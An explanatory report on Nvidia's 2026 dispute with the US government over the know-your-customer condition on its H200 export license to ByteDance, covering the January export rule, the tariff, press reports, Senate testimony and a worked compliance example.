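# Nvidia's dispute with the US government over the know-your-customer condition on its ByteDance H200 license

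## What is the H200, and why did ByteDance's purchase need a US license?

In early 2026 the US government and the American chip designer Nvidia disagreed over the terms on which Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. To ship the chips to China, Nvidia needed an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign buyer. The government was ready to grant one only with conditions, which Nvidia had not accepted. The disputed condition was a know-your-customer requirement, meant to keep the chips from China's military.

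### The chip and the buyer

The H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. AI companies now buy them by the thousand because training a model and running it to answer users, which is called inference, both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. Nvidia announced the H200 on November 13, 2023, and expected the first systems to ship in the second quarter of 2024, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces HGX H200 Systems and Cloud Instances* (2023).

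The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and differs from the H100, an earlier Hopper chip, mainly in its memory. According to Nvidia, it has 141 gigabytes, nearly double the H100's capacity, and moves data to and from the processor about 1.4 times as fast. Nvidia also claims up to twice the inference speed on large language models for the same power, based on tests of models from 2023 or earlier. A gain is plausible because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data.

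By the time of the dispute, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had surpassed the H200 and the Rubin generation was on its way, but the government's new policy did not allow sales of either to China (Newsday, 2026). Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) ranked the H200 second-best among Nvidia's AI chips.

ByteDance wanted the H200 for several businesses. Besides its video apps, the Beijing company runs the chatbot Doubao and a cloud service, Volcano Engine, that rents computing power to other firms. Liu reports in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 and hoarded them because it feared Washington might suddenly cut off supply.

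Its plans for 2026 reached the press through unnamed sources, and the figures are hard to fit together. The South China Morning Post reported a budget of about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) for Nvidia chips, up from 85 billion, if H200 sales to China went ahead; Rajan (2025), relaying the story for Reuters, could not verify it. The Financial Times, as summarized in The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025), reported an expected purchase of 20,000 H200s at roughly $20,000 each. That comes to $400 million, less than 3% of the other paper's Nvidia budget, so if both reports were right the 20,000 chips were only a first order. (About 10,000 had arrived by August 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).)

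ByteDance had other sources of computing power. The American Bazaar reported that its chip design unit employed around 1,000 people and had made progress on a processor to match the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip tailored to China, at lower cost. ByteDance also spent billions of dollars leasing data centers abroad, where it could legally use Nvidia's most advanced hardware. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance gained access to Blackwell chips at a site in Norway. But leasing abroad could not give ByteDance a supply of powerful Nvidia chips inside China, under its own control.

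### Why the sale needed American permission

US law covers the sale even though factories in Taiwan make the H200 and the buyer is in China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, including foreign-made goods with more than a minimal amount of American content. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It keeps a list of controlled items and specifies which need a license for which destinations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.

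On October 7, 2022, a BIS rule brought advanced AI chips bound for China into this system (*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, 2023). With some exceptions, applications to ship the newly listed items to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it (ArentFox Schiff, *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, 2022). Exporters could still apply, but Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the practical effect as a bar on exports.

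The aim was to slow China's progress in advanced computing, including its military uses. American officials were especially concerned about what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, the policy of using commercial technology for military purposes. If that policy works as intended, chips sold to an internet company may not stay in civilian use.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces how Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. After BIS controlled the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS extended the controls to those chips in 2023, partly by considering a chip's total processing performance, and Nvidia followed with the H20. In 2025 the second Trump administration required a license for the H20 and then, in August,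 approved its sale in exchange for the government receiving 15% of the proceeds.

These were all reduced versions, whereas the H200 was the full product that Nvidia sold to American customers. Its processor came from the same generation as the H100, which BIS had controlled since 2022.

### From presumption of denial to case-by-case review

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He had informed China's president, Xi Jinping, and wrote, as quoted by DW, that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". Reuters noted at the time that Beijing had been telling Chinese companies not to use American technology, so it was unclear whether any sales would follow.

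BIS amended the regulation five weeks after the post with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), here called the January rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule kept the license requirement but changed how BIS judges applications. For the H200 and similar or weaker chips, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its merits. An exporter who meets every condition gets that review but may still be refused.

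Two technical limits define the chips that qualify. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its theoretical peak, with an adjustment for how long the numbers are. Chips work faster on short, imprecise numbers than on long, precise ones, so a plain count of operations per second would flatter a chip that handled only short numbers. The formula therefore multiplies speed by length:

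TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiplication and one addition as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, which assumes the chip can skip over zeros in the data. The official method excludes that shortcut, which halves the number to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, roughly three-quarters of the limit.

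The other limit is on total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips. This must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters separately from TPP because a fast processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, again about three-quarters of the limit.

The opening was also limited to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, such as ByteDance in Beijing. BIS still applied a presumption of denial to shipments to China from third countries and to sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, such as a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore.

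### The conditions on supply and testing

The exporter must certify certain facts to BIS to obtain case-by-case review. Several concern the US market more than what happens to the chips in China. The chip model must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes new designs made only for export. The exporter must also show that US supply is sufficient, so that filling a Chinese order will not delay any US customer's order. This requirement covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not meet it with a surplus of H200s if US customers were still waiting for Blackwells.

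Under a related condition, making chips for China must not take up foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise go to equally or more advanced chips for American users. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

The rule also caps export volume. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may total at most 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's first commercial shipments. If US customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau together could receive 500,000, or a third of the combined 1.5 million. That is stricter than Morgan Lewis's reading, which is that the cap reserves at least half of the supply for the US market. BIS counts shipments in the introduction to its rule, but the binding text uses aggregate TPP. The two methods give different results only if an exporter sends faster versions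 of a chip to one market and slower versions to the other.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing in the country, and it may have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller. It can test a sample it picks from each batch. It must confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speed don't exceed what the application states. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS wrote that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule itself only requires the laboratory to check performance.

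The remaining certifications deal with the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the physical security at the receiving site, and report on how the buyer checks its customers and on remote end users (those who would use the chips over a network).

### The 25% tariff

The government collects the 25% that Trump had announced as a tariff on imports, which the January rule does not mention. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 as one of them.

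Chips bound for China can face a US import tariff because they pass through the United States first. They are made in Taiwan, and Nvidia could in principle send them straight to China, but case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States, after a test on American soil. The law firm Covington (2026) wrote that the chips would "presumably" incur the tariff when they enter the country. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. If customs valued an H200 at the reported price of $20,000, the tariff would be $5,000 per chip, or $100 million on an order of 20,000.

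The tariff mostly doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, because the proclamation exempts imports for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and public-sector use, among others. Axios, in *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026), accordingly described the tariff as part of a deal that gives the government revenue from Nvidia's sales in China.

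The roundabout method has a legal background. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 analysis, it is debatable whether a tariff avoids these prohibitions. The statute behind the proclamation, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. Critics can argue that these chips are imports only because the government insists on testing them in the United States. Defenders can answer that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use and that a manufacturer could avoid it by producing in America. The first answer is weak because the exemptions cover so much. The second is stronger, though it offered no immediate way to avoid the tariff on a chip made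 in Taiwan. As of March 2026, no court appeared to have interpreted the ban on license fees.

### What "know your customer" means

The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking. To combat money laundering, governments require banks to verify a client's identity before opening an account and to turn away anyone the law bars them from serving. In the chip trade, it means finding out who will use the hardware and screening out prohibited users, including any who would only rent time on ByteDance's H200s.

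## What happened in February 2026?

Between February 3 and February 10, 2026, brief Senate testimony and two news stories citing unnamed sources showed that the US government had not settled its terms with Nvidia. H200 sales to China had looked close at the end of January. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said then that the license was being finalized and that he hoped China would let Nvidia sell the chip there. Beijing had already cleared a first batch for import but was still working out its own conditions.

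### The Financial Times report of February 3

On Tuesday, February 3, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Nvidia's H200 sales to China were still waiting on a US national security review nearly two months after Trump had announced them. Tanna and Mishra (2026) summarized the story for Reuters in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* but could not immediately verify it. Nvidia and the State Department had not answered Reuters' request for comment, sent after office hours.

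The holdup was in the interagency review, in which the State, Defense and Energy Departments examine a license application alongside Commerce. The Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis, but State was pushing for tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips in ways that would undermine US security. Tanna and Mishra don't link this aim to any particular condition. Their story is therefore evidence that State wanted stricter terms in general, but it doesn't establish that State was behind the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement.

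The Financial Times also reported that Chinese customers were not placing H200 orders until they knew whether licenses would be granted and on what conditions. Some of the conditions would govern what buyers did with the chips after delivery, so a company that ordered early would be committing money before it knew what restrictions it would have to accept.

*Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* (Lahiri, 2026), a market news item from the following week, reported instead that Chinese technology firms had placed orders far beyond the available stock and that Nvidia had asked its manufacturer, TSMC, to make more. The two accounts may refer to different months, or one may count expressions of interest as orders while the other does not. Either way, Chinese companies evidently wanted the chip. Resellers described black-market servers with eight H200s selling at a 50%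 premium. If buyers were holding back from Nvidia in early February, uncertainty about the terms is a more likely reason than lack of interest.

### The Reuters report of February 4

A day later, Reuters published an exclusive that named ByteDance as the buyer. The Financial Times had described a disagreement between two departments, but *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) described one between the government, which was ready to approve the sale, and Nvidia, which had not agreed to the conditions.

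Everything specific to ByteDance in that story came from one unnamed person, who said that the US had told Nvidia about two weeks earlier that it would approve the license. That would have been around January 21, within a week of the January rule taking effect. The same person said that Nvidia had not accepted the KYC requirement "as now drafted", among other conditions. Freifeld had two more sources, as well as that person, for the wider claim that Nvidia was negotiating the terms of H200 licenses for companies in China, so that claim is better supported than any detail about ByteDance.

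Other outlets soon carried the news but added no evidence. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), for instance, published the same day, attributes its account to Reuters and the same single person. ByteDance could not be reached, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond.

Only Nvidia answered on the record. Its spokesperson denied that KYC was the issue but said the conditions had to be "commercially practical". The spokesperson did not confirm whether or when the government had offered to approve the ByteDance license. The remark about practicality fits the report that terms were still open, since a company satisfied with its terms would have had little reason to make it. Nvidia and the unnamed person disagreed about which condition was holding up the license.

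The words "as now drafted" suggest that Nvidia was resisting a particular version of the requirement and might have accepted another. Freifeld did not quote the draft or list the "other conditions". A longer version of the story, carried by The Standard, gave background from the January rule, including its demand for "rigorous" customer screening. But that rule sets out what every applicant must certify, whereas a license condition is a duty written into one license and can go further. Readers could therefore learn what the government asked of all exporters, but not how much more, if anything, it was asking of Nvidia.

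Freifeld's sources still expected the sales to go ahead once the government had dealt with the security concerns, because Trump had personally approved them. They expected the same for similar chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. In the longer version, one source thought at least some chips would probably reach China by Trump's planned meeting with Xi in April. No official gave a date for the license.

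### Why a signal of approval was not yet a license

The government said in January that it would approve a license, but Nvidia still didn't have one in February because of the steps that normally come between the two. A former Commerce official described them to Reuters for the longer version of its story. Commerce circulates a pending license to the other departments with proposed conditions. Once they agree, Commerce may send the conditions to the applicant to see whether the company can accept them. The applicant may suggest changes, which go back to the departments for agreement.

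If the ByteDance application followed this course, Nvidia received a draft in January and was told that the government would approve the sale on those terms. Nvidia did not yet have permission to ship, and it could still propose changes to the terms, which would need the departments' agreement.

The two news reports seem to conflict, but they are compatible, because a government can be willing to approve a sale while its departments still disagree about the conditions. Still, if the departments had agreed on conditions by about January 21, it is not obvious why State would be asking for tougher ones on February 3. The Financial Times may have been describing H200 applications as a group, with ByteDance's further along than the rest. Or Nvidia's objections may have sent the ByteDance draft back to the departments, giving State a second chance to argue for stricter limits. Neither report settles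 the matter.

### Lutnick's testimony of February 10

Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, whose department includes BIS, was the first official to speak publicly about the terms after these reports. He did so at a hearing about internet access. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of Broadband Deployment Funding at the Department of Commerce* (2026), Lutnick was the only witness on February 10 before the subcommittee that handles the Commerce Department's budget. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, presided.

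Most of the discussion concerned a federal program to bring broadband to places without it, and what to do with about $21 billion the department had not needed to spend. Senators also questioned Lutnick about his past contacts with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Confirms No Effort to Rescind BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* led with those questions. Chips were a side topic. Lawder, Alper and Rozen's *U.S. won't impede American companies' access to Nvidia chips, Lutnick says* reports one remark in which he called American firms' demand for Nvidia's chips "vast" and said the administration did not want to stand in their way. The remark matches the supply conditions in the January rule but has no bearing on who would use the chips in China.

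Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked the question about Chinese users. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for more than 30 years and had just come from one of its meetings. According to Rev's hearing transcript, *Lutnick Congressional Testimony*, Reed said that uniformed officers were "quite concerned" and thought the sales would give China a technological advantage. He noted that Nvidia had to self-certify that the chips were not for military intelligence use. (In the transcript, Reed attributes this requirement to Congress, but it comes from the Commerce Department's January rule, and he may well have said "Commerce".) He then asked Lutnick how the department would track where the chips ended up and enforce the conditions.

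Lutnick replied that the license terms were "very detailed", that his department had worked them out with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them. Reed asked whether he trusted the Chinese to live with the terms too, and to keep to their contract with Nvidia. Lutnick said, "I'll leave that opinion to the President of the United States."

Reed called the decision to sell "tragic, difficult and wrong". He warned that China would exploit any intellectual property it could get. He also said that chips could reach China through planned sales to the United Arab Emirates. A buyer there could build the chips into another device and sell it to China, where someone could take them out again. Without "real oversight" by Commerce, he said, the chips would be misused in ways that harm American forces. Lutnick did not answer this because Moran then took over the questioning.

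The only new information in Lutnick's reply was his public confirmation that State had helped shape the terms, which until then had rested on the Financial Times's unnamed sources. He did not answer Reed's question. Detailed terms do not show how Commerce would detect violations, and he described no inspections, reports or penalties. He also did not mention ByteDance or the KYC requirement in the exchange. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (Alper and Lawder, 2026) linked his words to that dispute by presenting them alongside the previous week's report that Nvidia had not agreed to the conditions.

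### Did Lutnick say the terms were non-negotiable?

Lahiri's summary, published the next morning, describes the terms as "detailed and non-negotiable", which could have led some readers to think that Lutnick had ruled out any bargaining. "Non-negotiable" is probably Lahiri's paraphrase of "must live with". Lahiri does not put the word in quotation marks and cites Reuters for the testimony, but the word does not appear in Alper and Lawder's Reuters story or in Lutnick's exchange with Reed.

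The paraphrase is a possible reading, but stronger than the original. "Must live with" could mean that Nvidia had to take the terms on offer or give up the sale, which fits the news of the week before, when the reported problem was that Nvidia had not accepted the draft. It could also mean that Nvidia would have to obey the terms once it held a license, as any licensee must. That reading fits Reed's question better, since he had asked about enforcement, not negotiations.

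In Rev's transcript, Lutnick says that Nvidia "must live with" the terms and then that it "must", followed by an inaudible word and "to". The missing word might have shown whether he was talking about compliance ("adhere") or telling Nvidia to accept the offer ("agree"). The Reuters quotation stops before this phrase.

Even on the harsher reading of Lutnick's remark at the hearing, Nvidia could still propose changes to the terms, and the departments could still agree to them. But a concession would be more awkward for Lutnick now that he had told senators the terms were worked out.

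### The questions about China policy

About ten minutes after Reed finished, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, returned to the subject of chips and raised the affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions on a listed company to its subsidiaries and other related firms. Van Hollen supported the rule because restricting a company did little good if its subsidiaries could still get the restricted goods. He asked why the administration had repealed it and whether Lutnick planned to bring it back.

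Alper and Lawder explain that the US had pledged to postpone the rule by a year, so "repealed" was not quite right. The pledge was part of a trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025. The rule would have barred shipments of American technology to thousands of Chinese firms. It concerns much the same problem as the KYC requirement, because both require someone to find out whether an acceptable customer has ties to a forbidden one.

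Lutnick again declined to defend the policy as his own. He said the president and the secretary of state were in charge of relations with China, and "we follow their lead". Van Hollen objected that the administration's trade ambassador had told him to ask Lutnick, who was now referring him to Secretary of State Marco Rubio or the president. Lutnick then offered a partial explanation, citing "the weaponization of critical minerals and rare earths and magnets", materials for which American manufacturers depend heavily on China. He said resolving such matters was up to Trump and Rubio.

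This answer helps explain the earlier one about trust. The Commerce Department issues the licenses, but its secretary presented chip exports as part of a larger bargain with Beijing that other people were negotiating. Saying publicly that China could not be trusted would have undercut a sale the president had approved, and the opposite answer would have been hard to defend to a senator who had just cited military officers' worries.

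On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under the new policy, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Later that week, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had approved "small amounts" for customers in China but that the company had earned nothing from them so far, Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*.

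## What did the know-your-customer condition require?

The government did not publish the draft KYC requirement that Nvidia had reportedly not accepted, but the KYC provisions in the January rule are public. They set the minimum Nvidia had to certify about ByteDance.

### What is public about the draft

Freifeld described the purpose of the draft but not its wording, and little more has become public since. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, testified that his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. On November 19 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records.

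The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), covers how many chips companies asked to sell, how many BIS approved, and some of the intermediaries. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) adds figures for individual buyers. Neither quotes a KYC condition or any other license condition.

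Nvidia told reporters that the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes" but did not list the conditions. The Commerce Department replied that it had based its H200 licensing on the January rule. The rule is therefore the best public guide to what the government wanted, though Nvidia's remark suggests that the licenses also included terms that were not in the rule.

### Which users the rule excludes

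The rule lists its certifications in nine numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs one to three and nine cover the chip's specifications, supply, export volume and testing. Paragraphs four to eight cover the buyer and its users.

In the fourth paragraph, Nvidia, as the applicant, confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no forbidden party is involved in the transaction or will get remote access to the chips. Remote access needs separate mention because a check on who received the hardware would identify only ByteDance, not customers who rent computing time.

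The rule forbids parties on the Entity List, where BIS places foreign organizations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and people and firms under certain Treasury sanctions. It also forbids any "military end user", which the export regulations define to include the armed services, the national police and any organization that aims to support the development, production, upkeep or operation of military equipment. A Chinese company could fit that definition without being on any list, so ByteDance could not rely only on checking names against lists.

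The rule does not include the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies among its lists. According to J News Network, BIS approved sales of H200s and similar AMD chips to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which were on the Pentagon's list. BIS evidently did not consider being on that list enough to make a company a military end user.

The rule also sets no minimum amount of computing. If a forbidden user rents even one H200 for an hour, Nvidia's statement is false. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November 2026 on data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license only where the volume is "significant". The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*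 (2026), or about 760 H200s. The summary of the November rule mentions no change to the January certifications.

### What ByteDance had to show

News reports quoted the word "rigorous", which appears in the introduction where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the rule, but not in the binding text. The fifth paragraph of the binding text requires Nvidia only to obtain a description of ByteDance's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS. Those procedures must serve to keep out the users and uses that the fourth paragraph forbids.

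The text does not specify which documents ByteDance must collect, how far up a chain of owners it must look or how often it must repeat the check. US banking rules are more exact and require a bank to collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number from a person opening an account.

The word "rigorous" may still have had some force in practice, because BIS has discretion over each application and its officials can refuse the license or ask for more if a description has too little detail. But the standard is then whatever those officials will accept, which an applicant cannot look up.

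The sixth paragraph requires Nvidia to give BIS a list of any intended remote end users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and of any whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement applies to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out computing power over a network. For Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service, the list would presumably include most of the customers who might use the H200s. Nvidia does not have their names and must get them from ByteDance or another party to the sale.

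The paragraph covers only "intended" users, although a cloud provider's customers change over time. It includes no procedure for adding a customer who signs up after BIS grants the license, and it leaves unclear whether ByteDance may serve that customer before Nvidia reports the name.

It is also unclear who counts as an IaaS user. The term ordinarily covers a firm that rents servers but not a person chatting with Doubao. However, the rule's introduction describes the service as "including AI model training and inference", and a chatbot performs inference whenever it answers. BIS is unlikely to have wanted the name of everyone who uses Doubao. It is harder to tell whether a business that pays ByteDance to run a model for it counts as a user.

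Because ByteDance rents out computing power, the seventh paragraph applies too. Nvidia must verify that ByteDance "or any Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user" complies with the exclusions in the fourth paragraph. It must also verify two promises about models trained on the chips.

One promise concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other hardware, so controlling the chips doesn't limit who can use the model once its weights have been shared. Under the rule, ByteDance may not transfer weights trained on the H200s to an end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". The wording could mean that a transfer needs either a disclosed recipient or permission from BIS, or that it needs both. On either reading, ByteDance could not put such a model online for anyone to download, as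 many Chinese developers do, without first asking BIS.

The other promise is not to give a forbidden party remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the promise covers chatbots, since the text makes no exception for products open to the public. If ByteDance trained a version of Doubao on H200s and a Chinese army unit opened an account, the unit would have that kind of access.

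According to the introduction, the receiving facility must "manage and limit" the computing services it sells. The paragraphs limit who uses the chips and what for, but none caps the amount that ByteDance may rent out. The eighth paragraph, on physical security, again requires only a description and sets no standard for guards, cameras or regular counts of the chips.

### Who certifies what, and to whom

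Under these provisions, ByteDance screens its own users. Nvidia collects ByteDance's procedures, customer names and assurances, and certifies to BIS that the application meets all nine paragraphs. BIS and the other departments then examine Nvidia's filing. ByteDance certifies nothing to the US government under the rule, although it decides who uses the chips. Nvidia described itself to Freifeld as an intermediary between the government and customers who would have to comply.

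The paragraphs commit Nvidia to different degrees. The fifth requires it to pass on ByteDance's description of the procedures, which Nvidia can do even if the procedures later fail. The seventh requires Nvidia to "verify" ByteDance's conduct but lets it do this through ByteDance "if necessary". The fourth is much stricter. In it, Nvidia confirms that no forbidden party "will be granted remote access", without a qualifier such as "to the best of its knowledge". Nvidia is therefore vouching for future access to computers that another company runs in another country.

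Nvidia does not have to certify everything when it applies, because an applicant qualifies for case-by-case review if it commits to submitting the certification through BIS's online filing system before export. BIS could therefore approve a sale before ByteDance had handed over its customers' names. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's introduction, according to which officials base their decisions on the information in the application.

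BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the filings by any method it considers appropriate. It can compare names with intelligence files or ask for records, but it does not have to visit a data center, and the rule creates no right to enter one in China. How carefully officials read the filings also depends on how much time they have. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

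BIS expected to receive 100 more license applications a year and estimated that applicants would spend 28.3 more hours on them in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but not to document how a large cloud company screens its customers.

The rule contains no penalty for a false certification, so the general prohibition in the Export Control Reform Act applies. The act bars anyone from making false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department in connection with an export, directly or through another person. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

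The government can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For ByteDance's reported $400 million order, that would be $800 million if BIS treated the order as a single transaction. BIS can also revoke the license or bar the company from exporting. The law firm ArentFox Schiff included "Certification Risk" in the full title of its note on the rule, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

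Nvidia would remain exposed after filing, because under the Act a certification stays in effect and the company must tell Commerce in writing if it learns that a material fact has changed. This partly makes up for the lack of a procedure for new customers, since a new tenant could make the original list materially wrong. But Nvidia can report only what it learns, and the rule does not require ByteDance to keep it informed.

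### An example: a university laboratory with a defense contract

Suppose a laboratory at a Chinese university wants to rent 64 H200s from Volcano Engine for a month to train a model that predicts how metal alloys behave at high temperatures. Most of the laboratory's work is on turbines for power stations, but it also has a contract to improve military aircraft engines. This mix of civilian and military work is the kind American officials worry about when they speak of military-civil fusion.

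ByteDance would first check whether the university is on the Entity List, which includes several Chinese universities with close ties to the defense industry. If it is, the rule bars the laboratory from using the chips, even for power stations. A listed university might try to rent them through a company it owns. While the affiliates rule was on hold, the university's listing would not have automatically covered the company, but letting the university itself use the chips through the company would still have been a violation.

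If the university is not on a list, ByteDance has to apply the definition of a military end user. The laboratory helps to develop engines for military aircraft, so there is a good case that it fits. ByteDance would then have to turn it away whatever the project, because the ban on remote access applies to the user. But the definition does not specify how much military work makes an organization a military end user, or whether ByteDance should judge the laboratory, its department or the whole university. A cautious company might refuse the entire campus, while a lenient one might decide that a single contract does not make the laboratory a military end user when it mostly studies power stations.

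Suppose ByteDance takes the lenient view. The chips still must not serve a military end use, so the laboratory cannot run calculations for the aircraft contract on them, but it can train the power-station model. A month later, the engineers on the aircraft contract find the model useful too. The laboratory already has the weights and runs them on its own computers. The promise about weights restricts transfers to undisclosed users, and here the user is the same laboratory. The rule does not settle whether this breaks the ban on military end use. Officials could argue that the H200s had served a military end use after all, and the laboratory could answer that it had no such purpose when it rented them.

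This assumes ByteDance knows about the aircraft contract. It would probably ask the laboratory to describe its project, and the laboratory could truthfully describe only the power-station work. The rule does not oblige ByteDance to ask about other projects, and the contract may be secret. Good KYC procedures would include a question about defense funding and a search of public tenders and publications. BIS could tell from ByteDance's description of its procedures whether they included these checks.

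Since the laboratory is in China, its name goes on the list of remote end users that ByteDance gives Nvidia. Nvidia could investigate the laboratory or rely on ByteDance's assurance. Either way, Nvidia certifies to BIS that no military end user will get access.

The list then goes to BIS and the other departments, where someone with access to American intelligence might recognize the laboratory. Officials could then refuse the license, or grant it on condition that the laboratory does not use the chips. They could do this only if ByteDance already knew of the laboratory when Nvidia filed its list. If the laboratory became a customer six months later, it might finish its month of training before any American official saw its name.

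After the training, the laboratory asks for a copy of the weights. The laboratory is on the list, so ByteDance may hand them over under the looser reading of the rule, but under the stricter reading it needs permission from BIS as well. If the laboratory then sent a copy to the aircraft manufacturer, or let the manufacturer use the model online, it would break a promise that Nvidia had to verify.

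If BIS later learned of the aircraft work, it might conclude that the laboratory had been a military end user all along. Nvidia's certification would then have been false, even if the laboratory had misled ByteDance and ByteDance had passed on the information in good faith. Prosecutors would have no criminal case against Nvidia unless it had acted willfully. BIS could still seek a civil penalty, or it could decide that Nvidia had taken reasonable care and take no action. BIS would have less power over the laboratory, because it could put the university on the Entity List but could not easily collect a fine in China.

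### What a stricter draft could have added

What follows is inference from the gaps in the January rule, except where a source reports a term.

The simplest change would have been to define "rigorous" with a binding list of steps. These might have required ByteDance to establish who owned each customer and to ask about military contracts. In the example, asking would have revealed the aircraft contract unless the laboratory lied. The draft could also have required Nvidia to report each new remote end user before that user got access, or to send BIS regular updates. Either requirement would have covered customers who arrived after the license was issued.

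A license could go further than the rule and require ByteDance to record who used the chips and show those records to an outside auditor or American officials. It could also require Nvidia to investigate ByteDance's customers itself, whereas the rule lets Nvidia rely on what ByteDance tells it. The government could also have widened the group of forbidden users, for instance to every company on the Pentagon's list. Or it could have barred ByteDance from renting out the H200s at all, which would have made most of the screening unnecessary but cut Volcano Engine off from the chips.

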